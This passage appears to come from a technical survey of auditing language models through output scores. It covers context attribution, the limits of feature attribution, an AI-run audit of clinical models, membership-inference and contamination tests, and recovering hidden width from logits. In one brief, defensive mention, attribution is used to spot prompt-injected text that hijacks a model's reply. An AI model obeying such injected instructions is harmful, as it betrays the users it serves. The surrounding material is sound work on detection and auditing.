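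Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), for all altered versions z

Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which words remain, and π(z) gives more weight to versions that are close to the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which for text is a cap on the number of words in the explanation. When g is linear, each word's weight in g is its attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. The explanation for one post gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's probabilities were enough to reveal a fault that was not apparent from its accuracy. But one of their examples used 5,000 altered versions of the input for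 a single explanation, which would be expensive with a large language model.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, brought the cost down for language models that answer from documents. Their method keeps or removes each sentence at random, scores the original answer, and repeats this a few dozen times. It then fits a linear formula to the answer's log-odds:

ln[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

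where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, about a third of what leave-one-out needs.

On three benchmarks and two open-weight models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat several alternatives at finding the sentences whose removal hurt the answer most. Two of the alternatives need the model's weights, because one adds up the model's attention to each sentence and the other uses gradients. For this question, an auditor with scores alone could do better than one who used the weights in a simple way. When an attacker had hidden instructions in a document to take over the model's reply (a prompt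 injection), ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. This is a favourable case, because the injection is usually the only thing in the prompt that could have caused the reply.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also measure accuracy by making new random removals and comparing the actual effects with those the weights predict. A rank correlation of 1 between the two means the weights put the effects in exactly the right order. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) uses this measure to compare ContextCite with three later methods on three open-weight models and three datasets.

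| Method | How it works | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | linear fit to random removals | 0.77–0.97 |
| AttriBoT | fast approximation of leave-one-out | 0.75–0.94 |
| TracLLM | search through long prompts with leave-one-out scores | 0.64–0.82 |
| TokenShapley | Shapley-style values from hidden states | 0.11–0.56 |

The later methods did not beat ContextCite, but the measure favours it because ContextCite's formula is fitted to predict the effects of random removals, which is what the measure tests. AttriBoT often came first on a different measure, the fall in the answer's log-probability after the top-ranked parts are removed. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) also reports a gain over ContextCite on a measure of this kind, using a method that chooses each removal based on earlier results. With the same number of queries, removing the method's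 top three segments lowered the answer's average log-probability by 0.92 in one test and 0.99 in another, compared with 0.80 and 0.72 for ContextCite. SHAP came close, at 0.88 and 0.99. The paper is wrong that ContextCite needs the model's full logit distributions. It needs only the probability of the original answer.

A linear formula can't represent the first and third rows of the table about passages A and B. In either row, the best linear fit misses each of the four log-probabilities by about 1.5. An auditor can detect this by checking the formula against removals that were not used to fit it. *SPEX* (2025) and its successor *ProxySPEX* (2025) add terms for combinations of parts. An auditor can't test every combination because there are far too many, but few of them matter much. In tests on sentiment and image captions, about 200 terms were often enough.

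Long prompts still require a lot of computation. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influences through the conversations of AI agents, puts one ContextCite calculation at 64 passes over the whole conversation. Access to the model's weights can help. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the leave-one-out values at once. The number of runs depends on the desired precision, not on the length of the prompt. They assume that the effects of complicated interactions die away quickly. Their method relies on gradients, and so far they have tried it on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

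### Documents or memory

A model may have learned the bridge's opening date in training, and could then give the same answer without any passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected attribution to reveal this, because no part of the prompt would then score high. But a passage could also score low because it is irrelevant or because the prompt contains another copy of it.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution scores can separate knowledge in the prompt from knowledge in the weights. They trained models on one set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them prompts that mixed passages from that set with passages from documents the models had not been trained on. After the training, the three methods that rely on the answer's log-probability gave lower scores overall. But when the researchers used the scores to sort the passages into the two groups, the best method was right 52% of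 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They changed a fact in the passages, such as moving a date by a few decades, and asked the question again. An answer with the new date had come from the passages, and one with the old date had come from memory. Across six open-weight models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the answers from memory still cited a passage.

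Abbas and colleagues used these results as the answer key to check how well scores alone could identify answers from memory. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages. Leave-one-out reached 0.54 to 0.67, and ContextCite, which they ran on one model, reached 0.51. The best approach compared the model's scores at the disputed token with and without the passages and averaged 0.79. Even this approach mostly detects whether the model knew the fact, not whether it used that knowledge. One model could produce 220 of the answers without any passages, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

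Changing the fact worked better than removing it because it forced the model to choose between two answers. It also needs no scores, so an auditor with text-only access can do it. However, the share of answers from memory depends on the size of the change. For one model, it rose from 4.6% when dates moved by 2 to 5 years to 16.3% when they moved by more than a century. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, also objected to the false date in about a quarter of cases. Current commercial models are much stronger and would probably notice false dates more often, which would make the test harder to interpret.

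### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The table about passages A and B showed that very different behaviour can lie behind the same Shapley values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result about methods with two properties. The first, completeness, requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data:

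Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The second property, linearity, applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature must then get the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that needs the model's weights.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance of repayment from income alone. It gives one applicant 0.7, and its average over all applicants is 0.5. Completeness requires income's attribution to be the difference, +0.2. That would be true whether a slightly higher income raised this applicant's estimate, lowered it or left it unchanged, because the attribution only compares the applicant's estimate with the average.

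Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models with many inputs, any behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution value for a feature. A test based on the feature's attribution therefore cannot be reliably better than guessing at telling two local behaviours apart. For example, if a test is guaranteed to flag at least 90% of the models that respond to a feature, it cannot also be guaranteed to clear more than 10% of those that don't. This limit applies when attribution is used, as it commonly is, to decide whether a person should raise or lower some value to get a better result, or to check whether a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

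The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values further away. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. Linear models don't, and attribution works well for them. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, which describe the model only near the input. Gradients are fully reliable for very small changes. If the model takes numerical inputs, an auditor without access to the weights can approximate gradients by changing one number slightly and querying again.

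Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show that attribution fails in ordinary use. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both tasks. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images. Integrated Gradients uses the model's weights, so access to weights doesn't solve the problem by itself. The problem comes from reducing a complicated function to one number per feature.

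The theorem does not strictly cover prompts whose passages are either present or absent, because it requires features with more than a few possible values. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result that is more relevant to duplicate passages. When features are correlated, no ranking of them can match the model, stay the same across equally good models and also order every pair. If two features carry the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and another on the second, so any fixed order will be wrong for one of the models.

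Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that an auditor first define the question precisely and then answer it with repeated queries. For example, an auditor can test whether a watermark matters by varying it many times and checking whether the prediction changes. This takes more queries than reading off an attribution, but it measures what the auditor wants to know.

### A blinded audit by queries alone

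Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much queries can reveal when an AI system chooses them. They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train four kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, to predict each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They made three faulty copies of each of the eight models. One underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. Most of the faults were large. In the subgroups, the log-odds were too low by 1, so a true risk of 50% was predicted as 27%.

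OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It was not told which models were faulty, and its only tool ran code that could send made-up patients to the model and get back log-odds. It had to write a surrogate, which is a formula that reproduces the model, and list any problems. Liu and Yang had set the rules for judging the replies in advance, and a program applied them.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 faulty models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra's surrogate formulas reproduced the models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler formula fitted by an analyst reached 0.959. GPT-6 Astra's formulas were also much longer,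 with a median of 128 terms against 42 for the analyst's, so they are good for making predictions but hard for a doctor to read.

The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 problem reports that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed, while Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. They examined the failures afterwards and found that 412 described real effects, nearly all of them small steps, that fell below the threshold for a problem. Another 79 were true only for some patients, and 164 (15% of all the checkable reports) described something that they could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed problems in 21 of its 24 runs on models with no planted fault. On the faulty models, however, it put the planted fault first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, so a reader who looked only at the first problem in each list would have missed just one of the faults it found.

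A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 faults, and none of its reports failed the check. The script had advantages because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of fault and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the prompt also told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of problem to look for. The study therefore doesn't show how well the script or GPT-6 Astra would find unexpected kinds of fault.

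Liu and Yang also repeated the audit of the two fault-free neural networks with their weights available. The mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Only six runs had the weights, but the small difference makes sense. An auditor describing what a small network computes would use the weights mainly to work out its output for any input, and the auditor could already get that output by querying the network.

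Language models are much harder to audit this way. The stroke models had 25 inputs, 21 of them yes-or-no questions, and the neural networks had at most two hidden layers of up to 32 units. An auditor can test every pair of inputs because there are only 300. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of positions, with tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position. The stroke models also behaved quite regularly, as the analyst's 42-term formula shows. Each query to them returned exactly the number that mattered, whereas a language model's behaviour is spread over many possible texts. The planted subgroups each contained 6% to 13% of patients, while the prompts that make a language model fail can be far rarer.

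### What a model responds to and how it computes the response

The surrogates in the stroke study show that a formula of 128 terms can match a set of decision trees almost perfectly, although the trees contain no such formula. Auditors can therefore learn from queries how the output changes with the input, but not the steps in between, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

Many audits need only the first kind of knowledge. To find out whether a hiring model treats applicants differently because of their names, an auditor can swap the names on otherwise identical applications and compare the scores for "interview" and "reject". If the scores differ consistently, the model responds to the name, and inspecting its layers could not overturn that finding. If they don't differ, the auditor has learned only about the applications in the test. The model might not infer an applicant's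 sex, or it might infer it but use it only in other situations, such as when two candidates are almost equal. The auditor can use more queries to test any such situation they think of. To look for situations they haven't thought of, some bias audits change the model's hidden states directly.

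## Can scores show what a model was trained on?

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders look for traces of it in a model's outputs. A novelist may suspect that a model was trained on her books, or an evaluator that it has already seen the questions in a test. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied membership inference, the task of querying a model to decide whether a given record was in its training data. They tested classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. Researchers have since tried membership inference on language models, mostly using log-probabilities.

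Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the log-probability of the training texts, so it should leave a trace in the scores, but the trace is faint. In the best-controlled measurement so far, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) found that one exposure to a document raised its log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable.

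Texts differ from one another by far more than that. A standard contract clause might average −1 per token and a modern poem −4, so a model can easily give a contract it never trained on a better score than a poem it did. The simplest test, a loss threshold, flags every text whose average log-probability is above a fixed value, with no adjustment for how predictable the text is. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried it on an image classifier, with equal numbers of training images and unseen ones. The test was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% came from the training data, and the rest were unseen images that were easy to classify.

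### Correcting for easy texts

One correction that takes little compute is to compare the model's loss with the size of the text after ordinary file compression, since predictable text compresses well. Another is to make small changes to the text and check whether the original scores better than the altered versions.

Min-K% Prob looks only at the least likely tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while training makes such surprises rarer. For the E least likely tokens, which make up k% of the text, the score is

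Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Shi and colleagues set k at 20, so the score for a ten-token sentence is the average of its two lowest log-probabilities. If these are −6 and −8 and the other eight are all −0.5, the score is −7, while the average over the whole sentence is −1.8. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% Prob still tends to flag unseen texts as training data when they are made up of common words, because they contain few surprising tokens. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's score for the probabilities of all the alternatives at that position.

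A more direct correction uses a second model, called a reference model, that did not train on the text. If both models give the text a high probability, the text is probably just easy to predict. The auditor subtracts the reference model's average log-probability from the target's and looks for an unusually large difference. For a fine-tuned model, the version from before fine-tuning is a natural reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses it this way, with one pass through each model. No such earlier version exists for a model's original pretraining data.

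The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, uses many reference models. The auditor trains some with the text and some without it, then records how each group scores the text. A normal distribution fitted to each group gives the likelihood of the target model's score if the text was in its training data and if it was not. The result is the ratio of the two:

Λ = likelihood of the score with the text / likelihood of the score without it

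Suppose models trained without a certain text give it an average log-probability of −2.50, models trained with it average −2.46, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.02. A target model that scores the text at −2.45 is 2.5 standard deviations from the first average and 0.5 from the second, so the likelihood ratio is about 20 in favour of the target having been trained on the text. For a slightly easier text, the two averages might be −2.45 and −2.41. The same score would give a ratio of 0.14, which is evidence against training. An "offline" version of the test needs less compute. The auditor trains only the models without the text and checks whether the target's score is unusually high for that group.

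| Test | Scores needed from the target model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | log-probability of each token in the text | a threshold |
| Min-K% Prob | log-probability of each token in the text | a threshold |
| Min-K%++ | log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position | a threshold |
| Reference model | log-probability of each token in the text | a similar model that did not train on the text |
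| LiRA | log-probability of each token in the text | many models trained on similar data |

All five tests use the model's scores for a text that the auditor supplies, so outsiders can run them on open-weight models but would need the developer's help to run them on the strongest closed models.

### How dates misled the early tests

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on their WikiMIA benchmark. Its training texts were 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its unseen texts were 394 pages about events from 2023 onwards, after the models had finished training. Min-K% Prob reached an average AUROC of 0.72, meaning it ranked a random training text above a random unseen one 72% of the time. Plain perplexity reached 0.67.

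But the two groups also differed in date. Pages about 2023 contain names and events that could not have been in an earlier model's training data, so such a model would predict them less accurately than the older pages, even if it had never trained on the older pages.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much the dates mattered. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile, and took their unseen texts from the part of the Pile set aside for testing. They then replaced the unseen Wikipedia texts with articles written from August 2023 onwards. The table gives each test's AUROC on Wikipedia for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

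| Test | Unseen texts from the same period | Unseen texts from 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss relative to compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Comparison with altered neighbours | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

When the texts came from the same period, most of the tests were barely better than guessing. No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub, where the best reached about 0.7.

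*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of Wikipedia texts, one from before 2023 and one from after. Pythia had trained on neither set, but Min-K% Prob still separated them with an AUROC of 0.7 because it was detecting the age of the texts.

This undermines one of the best-known applications of Min-K% Prob, Shi and colleagues' search for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They set the threshold with 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023, then ran the test on excerpts from 100 books in Books3, a collection of pirated books. The test flagged more than half of the excerpts from each of nearly 90 books, which the researchers called strong evidence of training. But all 100 books were published before 2023, so a test that detected only age could have given much the same result.

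Even with matched dates, it can be unclear whether a text counts as "in the training data." Duan and colleagues found that unseen Wikipedia texts shared about a third of their seven-word sequences with the training data, because articles reuse phrases and quote the same sources. When the researchers replaced a single token in a training text with a random one, the tests nearly always classified the result as unseen, though someone worried about leaked medical records would probably still count it as a leak.

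### The strongest attacks

The weak results could have meant that the tests were poor or that the models retained too little to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which by running LiRA at a scale few auditors could manage. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, the largest with a billion parameters, and used 128 of them in each main attack.

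LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in models that processed each training text once. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%. The AUROC rose much more, from 0.620 to 0.744, when the researchers halved the training data for a model with 44 million parameters and used it twice.

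Banaei and colleagues came closer to the way developers train models today. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's training data and the order in which the model processed it. They re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining with some new documents inserted. They started with 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real texts matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's original run used otherwise identical data, so it showed how the model would have scored the inserted documents without training on them.

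The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and that it processed once. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner, so training clearly had an effect. That effect was hard to detect without a reference model. Average log-probability gave an AUROC of 0.519, Min-K% Prob gave 0.527, and the best test of this kind reached 0.566. With the institute's own run as the reference, the AUROC was 0.767. A reference trained on the same data in a different order did nearly as well, at 0.745, but few developers publish enough for an auditor to train one. Using a public version of the model from before the last stage as the reference gave only 0.603.

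A test can have a good AUROC and still be useless for accusing anyone. Banaei and colleagues set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents. With the best possible reference, it caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. The detection rate was much higher, at 52%, for short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only when the threshold came from other posts on the same site. The equivalent figure for arXiv papers was 5.5%.

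Documents that appear many times in the training data are also easier to detect. Among arXiv papers, the catch rate rose from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight, though the rates for four and eight copies are based on only about 100 pairs each. This helps the owners of famous works, which tend to have many copies on the web.

The trace remained after the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The full official recipe left 89% of the average gain, although the AUROC fell to 0.697. The leading models of late 2026 are much larger than OLMo 2 1B and go through far more reinforcement learning, so these numbers may not apply to them.

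### How much a flag is worth

To judge a flagged text, an auditor has to compare how often the test flags training texts and how often it flags unseen ones:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of training texts flagged / share of unseen texts flagged)

If a test flags 2% of training texts and 1% of unseen texts, a flag doubles the odds that a text was in the training data, whatever those odds were before. Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 texts, of which 100 were in the training data. The test flags about 2 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so only 2 of the 101 flagged texts, or 2%, were in the training data. If half of the 10,000 texts had been in the training data, 67% of the flagged texts would have been too. An unflagged text is almost as likely to have been in the training data as it was before the test, because the test misses 98% of training texts.

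The OLMo test flagged 3.8% of texts that were in the training data and 1% of texts that were not, so a flag multiplies the odds that a text was in the training data by 3.8. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if 0.2% of the texts under suspicion were in the training data, fewer than 1% of flags would be right. If 5% were in the training data, 17% of flags would be right, and if 50% were, 79% would be.

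A test that identifies a few training texts with near certainty but does no better than chance on the rest would have an AUROC close to 0.5, yet it could still expose somebody's medical record. Carlini and colleagues therefore urge researchers to report how many training texts a test catches at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They applied LiRA to a small language model that had gone through its training text 20 times. At that rate, the attack caught only 1.4% of the training texts, but each flag multiplied the odds that a text was in the training data by 14.

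### Pooling many texts

An author usually wants to know about a whole book or archive, and small traces add up over many texts. In the OLMo study, the inserted document in each pair gained an average of 0.022 per token more than its partner, with a standard deviation of 0.031. That difference is only 0.7 standard deviations for a single pair, but averaging 13 pairs reduces the noise by a factor of √13, which makes the difference 2.6 standard errors. Thirteen pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The same test needed 87 pairs when the older public version was the reference.

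Maini and colleagues propose a method, dataset inference, that applies this idea to a dispute. The author supplies some published texts that the model may have trained on and some unpublished ones of the same kind, such as drafts. An arbiter, who can obtain the model's loss on any text, splits both sets in half. The arbiter runs many membership tests on the first halves and fits a formula that gives more weight to the tests that separate published from unpublished texts. The arbiter then applies the formula to the second halves and checks whether the average scores of the published and unpublished texts differ by more than chance would explain.

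The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the published texts. With about 1,000 passages from each of the Pile's subsets, Maini and colleagues got p-values below 0.1 for data that Pythia had trained on, and above 0.5 when they compared two sets of unseen texts. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, since when a model has not trained on the texts, the test would still wrongly conclude that it had about one time in ten.

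Pooling removes random noise, but any systematic difference between the two sets remains and looks more significant as the sets grow. Ren, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models*, using web pages and BBC news articles from 2024, which Pythia could not have trained on. With the news articles as the unpublished set, dataset inference falsely indicated that the model had trained on the web pages, and the p-value fell exponentially as they added more texts.

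Banaei and colleagues found that even a sensible-looking comparison can fail. Adding arXiv papers to the training data raised the scores of other arXiv papers, which were not in the data, by 0.042 per token. That is nearly twice the gain from training on a paper itself. When they compared 13 of these other papers with StackExchange posts that were also not in the data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

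Ren and colleagues avoid the need for a matching set by comparing each text with a paraphrase of itself. They keep the first half of a passage, have another model paraphrase the second half, and measure how much the paraphrase lowers that half's log-probability. If the model was trained on the passage, it should give the original words a higher probability after reading the opening, so the drop should be larger. Auditors still need some unseen texts to establish how large a drop is normal, but these can come from a different source. The method outperformed dataset inference in their tests. But a passage that many websites quote would probably also show a large drop, even if the developer had left the book it came from out of the training data.

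Some methods don't use scores. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and measures how much its written replies change on the rest. The replies change more if the model had already trained on the data. The method requires an API that allows fine-tuning.

### Testing for a benchmark's published order

Training data matters especially to evaluators because a model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can get a high score from memory, a problem known as contamination. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for contamination that needs no unseen texts for comparison.

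In many benchmarks, the order of the questions is arbitrary. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer the published order to any other, but a model that did may have learned which question follows which. The auditor joins all the questions into one long text, scores it, shuffles the questions and scores it again. If h of m random orders score higher than the published one, then

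p = (h + 1) / (m + 1)

If the benchmark's published order scores higher than each of 99 random orders, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. If the published order was arbitrary, a model that had not trained on the benchmark would produce this result only once in 100 tests.

Reaching very small p-values this way would take an enormous number of shuffled orders. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into about 50 blocks of consecutive questions. For each block, they subtract the average score of the shuffled versions from the score of the published order. They then test whether the average of these differences is above zero. Both tests need only the log-probability of a long supplied text.

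To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and planted ten benchmarks in its data. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared ten times or more. For one that appeared ten times, the p-value was about 2 in 100 billion. The simpler method would have needed some 50 billion shuffles to reach a value that low. In further trials, the test needed about four copies of a benchmark to detect it reliably.

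Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two other open models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions. But across about 30 tests, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time, and they call the result borderline.

A clean result does not rule out contamination, because the test misses paraphrased questions and would also miss a benchmark that the developer shuffled before training on it. The test can also give a false alarm if the published order was not arbitrary, for example because the questions are numbered or similar ones are grouped together. Oren and colleagues suspected this in at least 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU, a widely used benchmark. They urge benchmark creators to shuffle the questions before release and to state that they did.

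### Can membership inference prove anything?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary membership tests cannot support an accusation against a company. To convince a judge, the accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag a model that had not trained on the text. The direct way to measure this false-positive rate is to train the same model many times without the text. An outsider can't do this without knowing the rest of the training data, and even the developer could hardly afford the runs.

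Accusers therefore run the test on other texts that the model can't have trained on, and treat the share it flags as the false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues object that this share can differ from the chance of wrongly flagging the text in dispute. In their example, randomness in training gives a model a 50% chance of scoring one particular unseen text as excellent, while every other unseen text gets a bad score. If that one text is in dispute, its false-positive rate is 50%, but testing the others would suggest a rate of zero.

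The date problem makes this worse. Choosing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection only partly solves it. Such texts are well matched, but an author can't learn anything from them about a book published ten years earlier. The developer may also have collected some sources long before the official cut-off, in which case none of the texts in the test would be in the training data.

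Their main objection to dataset inference is that publishing a text changes what the rest of the web says, so an unpublished version is not a fair comparison, even if it was just as likely to be the one published. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the novels would still give the published version a better score than a version about Leo Osborne, because it trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

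In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often flag records the model never trained on if they closely resemble a training record. They describe how, if an auditor presented a flagged record as evidence in court, the company could run the same test on similar records it had never used and show the jury how many were flagged.

The argument applies to texts that nobody prepared in advance. Zhang and colleagues offer sound alternatives, one of which is to plant a canary, a random string added only for this test. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of an article and later compare the model's score for that number with its scores for the alternatives. If N numbers were equally likely to be chosen and the true one ranks among the top k, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. For example, if the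 true number ranks above 999 random alternatives, the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The guarantee holds for any model because the newspaper chose the number at random and nobody has a reason to quote it.

Announcing a random order for a benchmark works for the same reason. Publishers can also watermark their texts by using a secret random key to favour certain words slightly, then test whether a model has learned the preference. These methods all need preparation before publication, so they can't help an author whose books are already online. A developer might also remove hidden strings when cleaning the data, and the OLMo and benchmark experiments suggest that the signal from a single copy would often be too weak to detect.

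For existing texts, the most convincing evidence is verbatim extraction, in which the auditor prompts the model with a short opening and it continues with the original words. If a model that had never trained on a 50-token passage gave each token a probability of 0.3, it would write the passage about once in 10²⁶ attempts. Zhang and colleagues recommend long, unpredictable passages and short prompts, so that the model can't guess the words or copy them from the prompt. Extraction requires only text access, but scores can also reveal a passage that the model would reproduce too rarely for an auditor to find by sampling.

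Extraction finds only text that a model has memorised well enough to repeat. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well LiRA detected it, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that the text was absent from the training data. A successful extraction shows that the words were in the training data, but the model could have learned them from a quotation on another site.

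Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that copyright plaintiffs, such as *The New York Times* in its case against OpenAI, typically rely on extraction, which means showing that the model can reproduce parts of their work. In another case, authors pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, which is much weaker evidence because a model could learn a plot from Wikipedia.

### What the training data would settle

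An auditor with the training data can search it for the text. Banaei and colleagues needed documents that were new to OLMo 2, so they checked theirs against all 8.3 tebibytes of its published data for shared passages of at least 40 words. They had to replace 156 documents that they had expected to be new. A search like this also shows how many copies there are, where they came from and at what stage of training the model processed them. An auditor could not reliably work out any of this from scores.

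The search can miss paraphrases and short excerpts, and the auditor must trust that the developer has handed over everything. Checking this would take training logs or a rerun of part of the training, like the one in the OLMo study. Scores would still be useful alongside the data, because a text can be in the training data and have almost no lasting effect on the model. In the OLMo study, documents that the model processed early in the last stage had lost at least 79% of their measured peak gain by the end.

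## What do scores reveal about a model's size and parameters?

Developers of closed models usually keep both the design and the training data secret. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size and all details of its architecture. Scores can still reveal a model's hidden width, often exactly. The hidden width is how many numbers each hidden state contains. The LLaMA models that Meta released in 2023 have widths of 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192. The same scores also reveal much of the output matrix.

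### Why logits fit into a small space

Let W be the output matrix and h the final hidden state, whose product gives the logits. If the width is d, then h contains d numbers and W has d columns, each with one entry per vocabulary token:

z = W h = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

Here w₁ to w_d are the columns of W. They are the same for every prompt, and the prompt affects only the amounts h₁ to h_d. Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same d columns, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

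The table shows a toy model with five tokens and a width of two.

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, h = (2, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, h = (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The logits for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 plus those for prompt 2. Any other third prompt would also give a mixture of the first two lists, because two columns can't produce more than two independent lists. An auditor who saw only the logits could therefore work out that the width is two. From prompt 3's logits for A and B (4 and 5), the auditor could also work out the mixture, two parts to one, and use it to calculate the logits for C, D and E.

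The rank of the table is the number of independent lists in it. The rank cannot exceed the model's width, d. It equals d if the columns of W are independent and the prompts produce hidden states that vary in all d directions. Both conditions nearly always hold in large models.

APIs return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by a constant that changes from prompt to prompt. To remove this constant, the auditor subtracts the average of each prompt's log-probabilities from each of them. The resulting vectors still span at most d dimensions.

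### Finding the width of a real model

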